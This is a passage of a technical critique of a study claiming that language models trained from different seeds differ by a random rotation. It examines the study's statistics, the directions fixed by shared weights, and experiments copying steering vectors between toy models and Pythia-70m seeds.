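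Another of McCann's results also shows differences that no rotation can produce. In the shared group, he replaced each of ten components, such as an attention head, with its average output and measured how much the loss rose. The correlations between seeds were only 0.52 to 0.69. Removing a component from a rotated copy has exactly the same effect as removing it from the original, so the correlation would be 1 if the seeds were rotated copies and he had matched their heads correctly. The seeds therefore appear to distribute computation differently across their components, although McCann attributes the low correlations to the rotation.

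*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) provides separate evidence that a rotation captures much, but not all, of the difference between models. It compares language models trained separately on different languages, using a sentence's activation in one model to find its translation in another. This succeeded 0.2% of the time without a rotation and 88.7% of the time after a single Procrustes fit, which also lowered the average squared error from 2.258 to 0.689. An affine map, which can also stretch and shear the activations, lowered the error further to 0.439 but did worse at finding translations.

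### Testing for a uniformly random rotation

McCann claims that R is large and, more strongly, that it is statistically indistinguishable from a uniformly random rotation. In his summary of the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, he lists the stronger claim among the two results he would most like others to scrutinise.

The toy models do not support the idea that independently trained models differ by a random rotation. Distances in the independent group range from 10.80 to 11.25, within 5% of the 11.31 expected for a random rotation, which McCann counts as a match. However, the trace of a random rotation has a standard deviation of only 1, and a distance of 10.80 implies a trace of 5.7, more than five standard deviations from zero. One possible cause is the fixed position signal, which occupies six dimensions and is the same in every toy model. Six directions that kept their meaning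 would add 6 to the trace. McCann does not test this explanation, which is an inference from the published numbers.

In the shared group, the trace reaches almost 20, and the average cosine between a direction and its image is 0.11 to 0.31. McCann attributes the shorter distances in this group to the shared weights, which leave only part of the space free to rotate.

In Pythia, the middle 80% of the distances lie between 31.94 and 32.03, which matches the range of about 31.96 to 32.04 expected from a random rotation. The average trace is 0.3, so R can preserve few directions unless reversed ones offset them. But any matrix with a trace near zero would match the expected distances equally well, so McCann also examined the eigenvalues of R. These are complex numbers on the unit circle, and their angles show how far R turns the space in different planes. The angles of a random rotation are spread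 almost evenly around the circle.

He compared the 28,672 angles from the 56 matrices with 5,120 angles from random matrices, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.0027 for the pooled angles and 0.0068 to 0.0104 for single matrices, and the p-values were all close to 1.

These p-values are weak evidence because the test assumes independent observations. The eigenvalue angles of a random matrix repel one another, so they are much more evenly spaced than independent points. For 512 independent angles drawn from exactly the right distribution, the gap would average about 0.04, four to six times what McCann found. The test will therefore return a p-value near 1 for almost any evenly spread set of angles. A sound version of the test would compare each gap with the gaps of simulated random rotations.

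A matrix that is not random can pass both tests. For example, the matrix that moves every coordinate up one place and the last coordinate to the first has trace 0, so its distance from the identity is exactly √(2d), and its angles are evenly spaced. McCann checked for such reshufflings in Pythia and found that the nearest one to R was 29.6 away on average, about what he expected for a random matrix. An exact reshuffling with half the signs reversed would have given 22.6, so this rules out a strong preference for particular coordinates, though not a weak one. However, the same shift along d other perpendicular directions has the same trace and angles, and it need not lie near any reshuffling of the coordinates. The eigenvalues measure how far R turns the space without identifying the directions it turns.

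McCann also reports that the average cosine of the angles, 0.0006, matches the average for the random matrices to four decimal places. This match is a coincidence. The expected value for random matrices is exactly 0, and his 5,120 random angles come from just ten matrices, whose average would typically differ from 0 by about 0.0006.

The activations may also not determine much of R. McCann describes the activations before Pythia's first layer as extremely low-rank, meaning they vary in only a few of the 512 directions. Noise then determines most of the fitted matrix, which can look random whatever the true relation between the models. The same may be true to a lesser degree at other depths. Fitting R separately on two halves of the texts would show how much of it is stable, but McCann reports no such check.

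For steering, exact uniformity matters less than the typical cosine between a direction and its image under the rotation. An average trace of 0.3 at width 512 means an average cosine of about 0.0006, so the fitted rotations give no reason to expect a copied Pythia vector to keep or reverse its meaning. This is only an average, and a particular steering vector could still lie along one of a few preserved directions.

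### Decoder columns that match without a rotation

One of McCann's measurements conflicts with the idea that separately trained models differ by a random rotation. He trained a separate autoencoder on each seed and, for each decoder column, found the most similar column in another seed's autoencoder, without applying any rotation. At Pythia's intermediate layers, at least 99% of the columns had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. In the toy model's shared group, the average was 0.89.

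If R were random, such matches should not exist. Pythia's autoencoders have eight times as many columns as the model has dimensions, or 4,096. The best of n random cosines in d dimensions is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 4096}{512}} \approx 0.18$$

and the exact average is slightly lower. A cosine of 0.9 is far outside the range of chance. For the toy, with 512 columns in 64 dimensions, the formula gives 0.44. That is close to the threshold of 0.5, so the share of columns above the threshold is weak evidence there, but an average of 0.89 is still much too high.

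McCann explains this by proposing that the two seeds' decoders align while their encoders read from a rotated frame. But a rotation cannot affect only the encoders. If the second seed's activations are R times the first's, its reconstructions must be too, so its decoder columns must rotate along with its encoder's directions.

The autoencoders may be the cause. If McCann started them all from the same random numbers, each column began with a perfect match in every other autoencoder, and columns that moved little during training would still match at the end, whatever the models had learned. This is a conjecture, because he does not say how he initialised them. Alternatively, many columns in each autoencoder may point in nearly the same direction. If the seeds shared that direction, most columns would have a match even though R moved almost everything else.

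EleutherAI, the research group that released Pythia, found some support for the first explanation. It trained two autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only their random initialisation, and they shared only about 53% of their features. It would therefore be surprising if autoencoders for different models shared 99%. The comparison is loose, because EleutherAI used another type of autoencoder and the percentage depends on the rule for matching features.

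One could easily investigate the conflict by retraining the autoencoders from different random initializations, measuring how far each column moved from its starting value, or comparing the columns again after applying R. If the rotation is real and the features match, the cosines should be high after applying R and fall to about 0.18 without it. McCann reports only the unrotated cosines. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across* (2024) had already avoided this problem by comparing the feature spaces of different models with measures that a rotation does not affect.

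## The directions that shared input and output weights hold fixed

A steering vector copied between two models that differ by a random rotation R should have little effect on the target behaviour. But if the models share their embedding and unembedding weights, R must leave some directions fixed. McCann's transfer rule relies on these directions. He gives no formula for how much of a vector's effect they preserve, but a short derivation provides one.

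### The preserved subspace

Suppose the target model is a copy of the source model rotated by R. The same R then acts on the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix, as *ARO* stresses. A token with embedding vector e_t in the source has the vector Re_t in the target, and an unembedding vector u_i becomes Ru_i. If the two models share both matrices, then for every token in use

$$Re_t = e_t, \qquad Ru_i = u_i$$

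R must also leave every linear combination of these vectors unchanged. These combinations form the preserved subspace, which has k dimensions.

The other d − k dimensions form the rotated subspace. If w lies in it and s lies in the preserved subspace, then

$$Rw\cdot s = Rw\cdot Rs = w\cdot s = 0$$

because Rs = s and R preserves angles. So R moves the rotated subspace only within itself, and the shared weights place no limit on how.

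### How much of the effect survives

Any steering vector v is the sum of its projection p onto the preserved subspace and a remainder q in the rotated subspace. Its counterpart in the target model is Rv = p + Rq. The cosine between the copied vector and this counterpart is

$$\cos(v, Rv) = \frac{\|p\|^2}{\|v\|^2} + \frac{q\cdot Rq}{\|v\|^2}$$

If R is uniformly random within the rotated subspace, the second term has mean zero, and its standard deviation is the share of squared length in q divided by √(d − k).

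The effect on behaviour also depends on how the model responds. For a small dose, the effect in the source is proportional to g · v, where g is the gradient of the target behaviour's score. In the target model, the gradient is Rg. Splitting g into g_p and g_q in the same way gives an average transfer ratio of

$$\frac{g_p\cdot p}{g_p\cdot p + g_q\cdot q}$$

This is the share of the source effect that comes from p. It equals the share of squared length, ‖p‖²/‖v‖², if g points along v. Otherwise, it can be much larger or smaller.

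A model of width 3 shows the difference. The shared weights fix only the first axis. The steering vector is (0.5, 0.87, 0), so a quarter of its squared length is in the preserved subspace. The table gives the vector's effect for two possible choices of R and three ways the score could depend on the state.

| Score in the source | Effect in the source | Effect if R turns the second axis into the third | Effect if R reverses the second axis |
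|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First entry + 1.73 × second entry | 2.00 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Second entry | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 |

The vector and its overlap are the same in every row, but the transfer ratio ranges from 1 to −1. The gradient points along v only in the middle row. In that row, the ratio is 0.25 for the first R and −0.5 for the second. The average for a random R is also 0.25.

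### Four times the dose

Suppose a model has d = 64 and k = 16, and a vector v has ‖p‖²/‖v‖² = 0.25, the overlap expected of a random vector (16/64). If the gradient points along v, the copied vector keeps a quarter of its effect on average, so restoring the full effect takes four times the dose. The lengths below are multiples of the source dose, and the effects are multiples of the source effect.

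| Vector added to the target model | Length of the preserved part | Length of the misdirected part | Effect (mean ± standard deviation across target seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.25 ± 0.11 |
| 4v | 2.00 | 3.46 | 1.00 ± 0.43 |
| 4p | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Quadrupling the dose also quadruples the misdirected part. Because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small dose, the disturbance becomes about 16 times as large. Adding 4p instead avoids the misdirected part and halves the total length. Anyone with the shared weights can compute p without running the target model. These figures assume that the effect is proportional to the dose, which is true for small doses but may not hold at four times the original dose.

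McCann reports a fourfold dose for one of his toy vectors but doesn't report any vector's overlap with the preserved subspace, so the match with this example does not test the formula.

The derivation supports the first two parts of his rule, that a vector in the preserved subspace should transfer cleanly and that one partly outside it should usually transfer in part. It does not support the third part, that a vector mainly in the rotated subspace has an inverted effect. When the vector lies entirely in the rotated subspace (p = 0) and that subspace has 48 dimensions, the cosine between v and Rv has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.14, so the effect should be weak and reverse in about half of the target seeds. With the quarter overlap above, it should reverse in only about 1% of them.

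### Fixed dimensions in the toy models

McCann did not measure k in his toy models, but the traces implied by his published distances give a rough estimate. If R fixes k dimensions and is random on the rest, its trace averages k, with a standard deviation of about 1. In the group with shared weights, the traces run from 6.8 to 19.8, so about 7 to 20 of the 64 dimensions stayed fixed, depending on the seed and depth.

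For comparison, an output with n answers in the toy model can fix at most n − 1 dimensions. Each output passes through a softmax, and adding the same constant to all of its scores doesn't change the result.

| What the seeds share | Most dimensions it can fix |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of the 9 tokens in use | 9 |
| Position signal | 6 |
| Output for the current token, 9 in use | 8 |
| Output for nesting depth, 0 to 8 | 8 |
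| Output for validity, yes or no | 1 |
| Total | 32 |

The estimate of 7 to 20 is well below 32. Some of these directions may coincide, since one of the model's tasks is to copy the current token from input to output. The seeds may also not be exact rotated copies of each other, in which case the shared weights need not hold the full subspace fixed.

A third possibility is that the activations vary too little in some directions to determine R there. McCann's comparison of two checkpoints from one training run, at steps 30,000 and 58,000, suggests that this matters. The activations changed so little between the two that an autoencoder trained on one checkpoint still explained 90 to 95% of the variance in the other. Yet the fitted R at the input was 10.4 from the identity, which implies a trace of only about 10. The input activations can vary in at most 15 dimensions, 9 for the tokens and 6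 for position, so they could not determine R in the other 49. The large distance at the input therefore need not mean that the model's directions moved, and the estimates for the shared group may be too low for the same reason.

A few fully preserved directions can also give the same trace as many partly preserved ones. For example, twenty directions with a cosine of 1 contribute 20 to the trace, and so do forty with a cosine of 0.5.

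In the independently trained group, the shared six-dimensional position signal could explain the highest trace, 5.7, but not the lowest, 0.7, which is about five standard deviations below 6. In the low-trace cases, either the position directions did not keep their meaning or the activations at that depth no longer determined them.

A direct check would be to apply each fitted R to the position directions and the shared unembedding vectors and measure how far they move. McCann does not report this measurement for either set.

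### Why a large vocabulary leaves nothing to rotate

The preserved subspace is small in the toy model because the vocabulary is small. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and a width of 2,304. If 2,304 of its unembedding vectors are linearly independent, they span the whole space, so an R that leaves them all unchanged must be the identity. Sharing either matrix would then be enough to hold every direction fixed.

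In practice, some directions may be only weakly fixed. If no token's vector has much of a component along a direction, moving that direction barely changes the output. The toy model's unused tokens, 31 of the 40 in its vocabulary, are an extreme case. If the output matrix scores these as well, counting them would raise the limit in the table from 32 to 63 of the 64 dimensions. But the model only has to give these tokens low scores, not distinguish between them, so most of these directions can move with little effect on its predictions.

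Shared weights therefore preserve a subspace of intermediate size only if the vocabulary is small or the models share only some of those weights. For example, two models might share only an output that chooses between two answers, which fixes a single direction. Two ordinary language models that shared a full unembedding matrix should need almost no rotation, and a vector copied between them should transfer cleanly whatever its direction.

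McCann's experiments do not test this prediction. His toy models share input and output weights but have a tiny vocabulary, while his Pythia models have an ordinary vocabulary and separate input and output weights. The two sets of models also differ in size, task and training data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of sharing weights.

### Where the symmetry is only approximate

The derivation assumes that researchers have absorbed the normalisation gains into the neighbouring weights, as McCann did. Without this step, far fewer rotations are possible. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) proves that a model with distinct gains then allows only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. In five public models, Sweeney found no two coordinates whose gains matched at every normalisation step.

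Gains also matter at the output. McCann lists the embedding matrix and three output matrices as frozen but does not list any gains. If each toy seed learned its own gains just before the output, the effective output weights would differ between seeds, and the preserved subspace would be only approximately the same across them.

A larger problem is that two trained models are never exact copies. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) treats LayerNorm, biases and shared parameters as disturbances that make an ideal symmetry approximate or smaller. Sweeney notes that separately trained models compute different functions, so they may not have an exact symmetry between them. For example, removing the same component from two of the toy seeds affected their losses differently.

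For models that are not exact copies, the shared output matrix still guarantees one thing. Every u_i is at right angles to q, so the direct change in a token's score is

$$\alpha\,u_i\cdot v = \alpha\,u_i\cdot p$$

in both models, apart from differences in normalisation. The layers after the steering point also read the vector, however, and each model trained these layers separately. They may respond differently even to p, and one model's layers might amplify a direction that the other's cancel. In the refusal experiments of Cheng and colleagues, much of the effect depended on such later layers. Shared output weights are therefore a stronger guarantee near the end of the model, where fewer layers remain.

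Shared embeddings do less to hold directions fixed in later layers. They fix each token's vector as it enters the model, but later layers can overwrite that information or use the same directions for something else.

### A small part of the vector can carry most of the effect

A vector's share of length and its share of effect differ greatly in practice. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, measured both in four chat models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They asked the models whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given context, with the answers labelled A, B and C. They built difference-of-means vectors from activations just before the answer, about three quarters of the way through each model's layers.

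They then tested whether the vectors promoted the answer letters or their meanings by changing the labels while keeping the vectors fixed. For example, they might apply a vector built with "expected" as answer C to questions where "expected" is answer A. A vector that encoded the meaning would now promote A, but these vectors mostly still promoted C. Across five new labellings, the effect on the original letters was 3.00 to 4.13 in log-probability, compared with −0.97 to 2.18 for the original meanings.

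To locate this effect, Gao and colleagues computed the gradient of the difference between two letters' scores with respect to the activation, on many prompts. For each model, they kept 4 to 16 directions, which together captured at least 90% of the gradients' squared length on new prompts. They split each steering vector into its projection onto these output-sensitive directions and the remainder. Each effect in the table is the change in how far the target answer's probability exceeds that of the other answer in the pair.

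| Vector added | Share of squared length | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the original meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole steering vector | 100% | 0.215 | 0.018 |
| Output-sensitive part | 15.4% | 0.207 | 0.011 |
| Remainder | 84.6% | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Remainder, scaled to the full length | | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Random vectors in the output-sensitive subspace, as long as that part | | 0.009 | 0.009 |

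The output-sensitive part kept 96.3% of the letter effect, and the remainder kept 1.0%. If another model preserved only the output-sensitive directions, the formula would predict a transfer ratio of about 0.96 for this effect, although the overlap is only 0.154.

Part of this concentration follows from the method. To first order, a vector's effect on the letters' scores is its dot product with the gradient, and the chosen directions contain most of the gradient. The part of the vector outside those directions could therefore have little effect unless the response was strongly nonlinear. The experiment also shows that a few directions suffice for many prompts, and that the vectors overlap with them far more than the under 0.5% expected by chance in each model. The first-order approximation was fairly accurate, with a correlation between predicted and observed changes of 0.96 at a coefficient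 of 0.2 and 0.83 at 0.8, the value used in the main experiment.

The random vectors had little effect on the target answer, although they changed the answer probabilities overall by nearly as much as the output-sensitive part did. So a vector in a subspace that strongly affects the output won't necessarily change the target answer much, because its direction within that subspace also matters.

The small effect on meaning was less concentrated, and the remainder accounted for about a third of it (0.006 of 0.018). A vector for a behaviour that does not depend on a few answer tokens might therefore depend more on directions outside the output-sensitive subspace.

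The vectors did not always follow letters more than meanings, either. When the researchers also varied the labels' symbols and the order of the answers, Qwen's vectors followed meaning more than labels. On a second dataset, Social Chemistry 101, which covers social norms, the vectors also followed meaning more on average across the four models. The researchers located the effect only on the first dataset.

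These output-sensitive directions also differ from the ones that shared unembedding weights would fix, because the gradients include the response of the later layers. Gao and colleagues scaled the difference between two letters' unembedding vectors to the length of the steering vector. Adding this scaled difference produced a letter effect of 0.152, compared with 0.417 for the average gradient at the same length. The output weights alone therefore give a direction that works, but the later layers make other directions considerably more effective.

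### Whether output weights predict successful steering

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests whether the output weights can be used to predict where steering will work. The test uses the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to an earlier layer's activations, as if the model ended there. The lens's accuracy is the share of prompts for which the correct next token gets the highest score.

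Billa compared this accuracy with the success of difference-of-means steering on up to 24 concepts in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Each concept had two one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and steering succeeded when it raised the target word's probability on prompts where the other word was correct. The rank correlation between a concept's best logit-lens accuracy and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Billa also passed the steering vector itself through the output weights. The target word's resulting score gave a correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 in three models.

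Output weights therefore predict success on these tasks, but less precisely than the overall correlations suggest. Many concepts had both an accuracy and a steering effect near zero, which raises the correlation. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma 2 2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. In Pythia-160M, the smallest model Billa tested, the correlation across all concepts was only 0.42. Output weights may also predict success poorly in McCann's Pythia-70m, which is even smaller.

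Logit-lens accuracy also helped to choose a layer to steer. In Gemma, it was zero in layers 0 to 15 for all five of Billa's broader tasks, and steering at the middle layer had almost no effect. A trained classifier could still identify the target answer with over 93% accuracy at every layer. Logit-lens accuracy and steering effects both rise towards the end of a model, so depth alone could explain some of the correlation between them. Controlling for the layer reduced that correlation from 0.78 to 0.51.

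The prediction can fail, as it did in Gemma for parity, where the answers are "even" and "odd". Individual activations decoded to the right answer fairly often, with logit-lens accuracy reaching 0.27. But the steering vector, which is the difference between the mean activations, ranked the target word below 13,000th in the vocabulary when passed through the output weights. Steering raised that word's probability by less than 0.01.

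All of these tasks measure the probability of a single word, which favours the direct route from the steering vector to the output. For refusal, Billa instead measured how well the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts, which does not involve the output weights. The case for output weights as a predictor is therefore much weaker for behaviours that span a whole reply.

Billa also found that logit-lens accuracy in Gemma predicted which concepts would steer well in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. Each model's steering vectors came from its own activations, so this is evidence that the same concepts are easy to steer across models, but it doesn't show that a vector from one model would work in another.

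## Steering vectors moved between training seeds: the experiments

McCann tested his transfer rule on six difference-of-means vectors, three in the toy models and three in Pythia-70m. He computed each vector in one seed and added it unchanged to other seeds. The results show that a copied vector can have a quite different effect in another seed, but no effect clearly changed sign.

### Three vectors in the toy models

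The toy vectors came from seed 0, and the targets were seeds 1 to 4, which share seed 0's embedding and output weights. McCann added the vectors in the second of the two layers, between attention and the feed-forward network, so only the feed-forward network stood between the vectors and the output.

| Vector | Result in the other seeds | McCann's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Depth shift, which changes the reported nesting depth | 1.02 times the effect in seed 0, at α = 2 | The shared depth output fixes the direction |
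| Sticky-invalid suppression, which stops the model reporting an error | The same effect takes about four times the dose | The shared validity output fixes part of the direction, and the last feed-forward network treats the rest differently in each seed |
| Closer-signal, which concerns closing brackets | At α = 0.5, accuracy falls by 0.183, with no effect in seed 0. At α = 1, the effect is 8.43 times that in seed 0 | The direction lies mainly in the rotated subspace |

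"Sticky" refers to the validity output, which changes at the first wrong bracket and keeps its new value for the rest of the sequence.

The three results are hard to compare because 1.02 and 8.43 are ratios of effects at the same dose, while the fourfold figure is a ratio of the doses needed for the same effect. If the effect grows with the dose, the sticky-invalid vector has a transfer ratio below 1 at any given dose. The ratio is then about 1 for the best-preserved vector, below 1 for the partly preserved one, and 8.43 for the least preserved. If a vector gradually lost its meaning, its ratio would fall from 1 towards 0, so the closer-signal result is not a more extreme case of partial transfer.

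The fourfold dose could also be explained without a rotation, by a difference in the size of the error signal. In McCann's description of seed 0, the second layer's attention averages the errors found so far, and the feed-forward network after it outputs "invalid" if that average is above zero. He added the vector between these two steps, so it had to push the error signal below that threshold. If the signal for the same error is four times as large in another seed, the vector needs four times the dose, even if its direction has exactly the same meaning in both seeds.

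McCann reports one number per result, without the spread across the four target seeds. The rule is also supported by only one toy vector for each of its three outcomes, and he derived it from those same vectors.

### Three vectors in Pythia-70m

For the larger test, McCann computed three vectors in seed 1 of Pythia-70m, at layer 3 of the residual stream, using 20 sentences per class for each. One vector contrasted positive with negative sentences, and another contrasted large with small numbers. The third concerned a bias between names, in sentences where the model must predict which of two people receives something.

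He measured the KL divergence that each vector caused in seed 1 and in other seeds. The divergence was 1.8 to 10.0 times as large in the other seeds as in seed 1, across all three vectors and every dose he tried. He classed all three vectors as inverted.

McCann does not report whether the vectors worked in seed 1. Adding the sentiment vector there should make positive words more likely, but KL divergence can't show whether it did. McCann also used only 20 sentences per class. In Braun and colleagues' Llama 2 experiments, vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, so a different set of 20 sentences might have given a noticeably different direction.

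Steering had three outcomes in the toy models but only one in Pythia, and McCann attributes this difference to the Pythia models' lack of shared weights. But the two sets of models differ in other ways too, as do the vectors and, at least for the closer-signal vector, the measure of effect. He could have made a much better comparison using five toy seeds he had already trained that share no trained weights, but he reports steering only for the group with shared weights. If his rule is right, the depth-shift vector should no longer transfer cleanly in the independent group.

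### The argument for inversion

McCann's reasoning has six steps.

1. Training seeds of one design compute the same function, but their residual streams differ by a rotation R.
2. Shared embedding and output weights hold some directions fixed, while R moves the others at random.
3. A copied vector keeps its effect if it lies along the fixed directions, and keeps part of it if it lies partly along them.
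4. A vector that lies mainly along the other directions has an inverted effect.
5. The Pythia seeds share no weights, so R moves every direction and inverts every vector's effect.
6. Rotating a vector to match the target model restores its effect.

The toy models trained from different seeds compute nearly the same function. The average KL divergence between seed 0's outputs and those of each of the other four was 0.00002 to 0.00019 nats. Their internal weights match much less well, even after McCann searched for the reordering of heads and neurons, the rescaling and the rotation that would best bring each seed's weights onto seed 0's. The worst-matching weight matrix still had a mean squared error of 0.26 to 0.30, while the threshold he had set for a match was 0.001.

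He also found that the rotation that best aligned the weights differed from the one that best aligned the activations. Practitioners fit R to activations, but the target model's weights determine how it responds to a vector. A rotation that aligns the activations well might therefore still not restore the vector's effect, which is a reason to test the last step of the argument directly.

The weakest point is the claim that vectors along the moved directions have an inverted effect. That claim doesn't follow from the steps before it, because a direction can lose its meaning in another model without gaining the opposite meaning.

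### Larger effects and opposite effects

McCann uses "inverted" in two senses. In the caption to his steering figure, he uses it for vectors that have a larger effect in other seeds than in their own. In the discussion, he writes that such vectors transfer "with inverted sign" and extends this to any pair of independently trained large models. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, he also describes the closer-signal vector as steering other seeds in the opposite direction.

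The Pythia measurements support only the first meaning. Suppose a model assigns two words equal probability, and a vector raises the log-odds of the first word by 0.4. If the same vector changes the log-odds by 1.2 in another model, the KL divergence is about 8.6 times as large, whether the change is +1.2 or −1.2. If the effect reverses exactly, from +0.4 to −0.4, the ratio of the KL divergences is 1, the same as for clean transfer.

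The evidence for an opposite sign in the toy experiment comes from α = 0.5, where the closer-signal vector had no effect in seed 0 but lowered accuracy by 0.183 in the other seeds. An effect of zero has no sign, so the other seeds could not have reversed it. McCann had also set training to stop some time after accuracy passed 99.99%, so almost any strong enough disturbance would lower it. The drop is good evidence that the vector damaged the other seeds' performance, but not that it steered them the opposite way.

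At α = 1, the vector did have an effect in seed 0, and the ratio was +8.43. The positive ratio shows that both effects had the same sign only if McCann divided signed effects, because a ratio of absolute values is always positive. The effect in seed 0 was also small. If he used accuracy at this dose too, the drop in seed 0 was at most 1/8.43, or about 0.12, because accuracy cannot fall by more than 1.

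It isn't clear what the vector was meant to do. McCann says in the paper that it amplifies the closing-bracket signal, but says in the forum post that it suppresses it. If he wanted to disrupt the processing of closing brackets, lower accuracy was the intended effect, and it was stronger in the other seeds. If he wanted to strengthen the signal, he would need to measure it, because accuracy doesn't show whether it rose or fell.

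### What a random rotation predicts

If the target is an exact rotated copy of the source, its state is Rh wherever the source's state is h. Adding an unrotated vector v gives

$$Rh + v = R\,(h + R^\top v)$$

The target therefore responds to v exactly as the source would respond to Rᵀv. If R is uniformly random, Rᵀv has the same length as v but points in a random direction. Copying a vector between two such seeds is then equivalent to steering the source model in a random direction.

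Other experiments suggest that random directions have little on-target effect on average. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes a method that controls refusal by rotating activations within a plane. When two random directions defined the plane, five of the six models tested showed little or no steering effect.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, came closer to testing a wrong rotation between models. For each word, they computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it, rather than a difference of means. They then fitted a rotation between two models' sets of directions. As a control, they paired the words at random before fitting.

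| Transfer | Correctly fitted rotation | Rotation fitted to shuffled words |
|---|---|---|
| Language model to image classifier | +3.10 | +0.06 |
| Image classifier to language model | +3.11 | −0.01 |

The figures are the rise, in nats, in the target's score relative to the alternatives, averaged over many pairs of models and many concepts. On average, the wrong rotation removed the effect almost entirely but did not reverse it, though the effect may have been positive in some individual cases and negative in others.

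The only rotation that reverses every vector is −I, the negative of the identity matrix. Its distance from the identity is 2√d, or 45.3 at width 512. McCann's fitted rotations for Pythia are on average 31.99 from the identity, so they cannot reverse most directions.

Consistent reversal would be evidence against his claim that R is random. Suppose he had measured signed effects for all three Pythia vectors in eight target seeds. If R were random, each effect would be negative about half the time. If the signs were also independent, the chance that all 24 effects were negative would be one in 2²⁴, or about one in 17 million.

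### Why the divergence could be larger in other seeds

The equivalence with random directions also changes what the Pythia ratios mean. If the seeds differ by a random rotation, a ratio of 1.8 to 10.0 means that a random direction disturbs the source model that many times as much as the steering vector does. The ratio would then not be evidence of anything special about the target.

This could well be true, because a difference of means may lie along directions in which activations already vary widely. Shifting activations along those directions may disturb a model less than an equally large shift along a direction in which they hardly vary on ordinary text. One could check this in seed 1 alone by adding many random vectors of the same length as each steering vector. If they disturbed the model no more than the steering vector did, a random rotation could not explain McCann's ratios.

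The ratios might also come from a difference in activation length. For small doses, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the dose, so ratios of 1.8 and 10.0 correspond to doses effectively 1.3 and 3.2 times as large. A target seed whose activations were shorter by those factors would produce the same ratios. An exact rotation preserves length, so it wouldn't account for this difference between the seeds. McCann does not report the activation lengths in his steering experiments.

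### When a reversal between seeds could be real

Individual reversals between seeds are still possible, and there are two situations in which they could be large.

The first is a small rotated subspace. If only one direction is free, an orthogonal matrix can only keep or reverse it, so half of the target seeds would show a complete reversal. If dozens of directions are free, as appears to be the case in the toy models, a near-complete reversal is very unlikely.

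The second is a vector that barely works in its source model. Let c be the cosine between the vector and the gradient of the target behaviour. For a small dose and a uniformly random R, the transfer ratio has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{c\sqrt{d}}$$

At width 512, the standard deviation is 0.044 if the vector points exactly along the gradient (c = 1) and 0.44 if c is 0.1. If the vector works no better in its source than a typical random direction, c is about 1/√d and the standard deviation is about 1. Its effect in another seed could then easily be larger than in the source and have the opposite sign by chance.

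The closer-signal vector might be such a case, because it had no effect in seed 0 at α = 0.5. A reversal of this kind is weak evidence about shared weights, since the vector never had a reliable effect to transfer. The sign of the effect should also vary between target seeds, whereas McCann presents inversion as the general rule.

### Where the closer-signal vector should lie

McCann assigns each toy-model vector to the preserved or the rotated subspace by reasoning about what it represents. He doesn't report how much of any vector's length lies in either subspace, although he could have computed this for the toy model from the shared weights alone.

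His assignment of the closer-signal vector is doubtful. The seeds share an embedding matrix that gives opening and closing brackets different starting vectors, and his own description of seed 0 lists "is a closing bracket" among the signals the embedding supplies. The seeds also share the output that identifies the current token, and this output has to distinguish closing brackets from opening ones.

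The vector's name suggests that it is the difference between activations at closing brackets and at other tokens. If so, it should therefore overlap with the preserved subspace at both ends of the model. The layers in between could have added a large component outside that subspace, whose size would have to be measured. A high overlap would count against the rule, because the vector should then have transferred at least partly.

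### The rotation that was not tested

The most direct test of McCann's account is to rotate a steering vector, add it to another seed, and see whether its effect returns. He reports no results from this test in the main text or the appendices.

His statements about this test differ. In the paper's abstract, he writes that a fitted rotation transfers steering vectors between models. Later, he lists this as a prediction and calls it "confirmed qualitatively", citing the vectors he copied without a rotation. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, he recommends the correction to practitioners but also lists it among the predictions whose failure could prove him wrong.

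Unrotated vectors could fail because the seeds differ by a rotation, because they learned different features, or because they learned the same features in an arrangement that no rotation can match. Their failure therefore can't confirm that rotated vectors work, but testing the rotated vectors would distinguish these explanations.

A fuller version of the experiment would add the following vectors to the models, all at the same small dose, and measure a signed effect such as the log-odds of positive against negative words. The predictions assume that models trained from different seeds are nearly rotated copies of each other.

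| Vector added | On-target effect if R is random | On-target effect if copying reverses the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Source vector, in the source model | Positive | Positive |
| Source vector, copied to the target | Near zero, with either sign | Negative in most seeds |
| The same vector with its sign changed | Near zero, with either sign | Positive in most seeds |
| Random directions of the same length, in the target | Near zero, with either sign | Near zero, with either sign |
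| Source vector, correctly rotated | Close to the source effect | Close to the source effect |
| The target's own difference of means | Positive | Positive |

The rotated vector should be compared with many random directions, because a single one can have a sizeable negative effect, as Shih and colleagues found in Llama. The target's own vector shows how strong an effect is possible in that model. Without it, a weak result for the rotated vector could mean either that the rotation failed or that the target is hard to steer. Murphy and Brostow included both comparisons, along with the shuffled rotation.

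The experiment would take little compute, since all of McCann's experiments together took about 19 hours on one consumer graphics card and he had already fitted the rotations. His released code, which contains the Pythia sentence templates, may also include results that the paper leaves out. He invited other researchers to repeat the work on larger models, but nobody appears to have published a replication of the steering results.

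### Which way to rotate the vector

McCann advises practitioners to rotate the steering vector by R before adding it to the target model. Whether this is correct depends on how they fitted R and how they multiply by it. He stores each activation as a row and chooses R so that

$$b R \approx a$$

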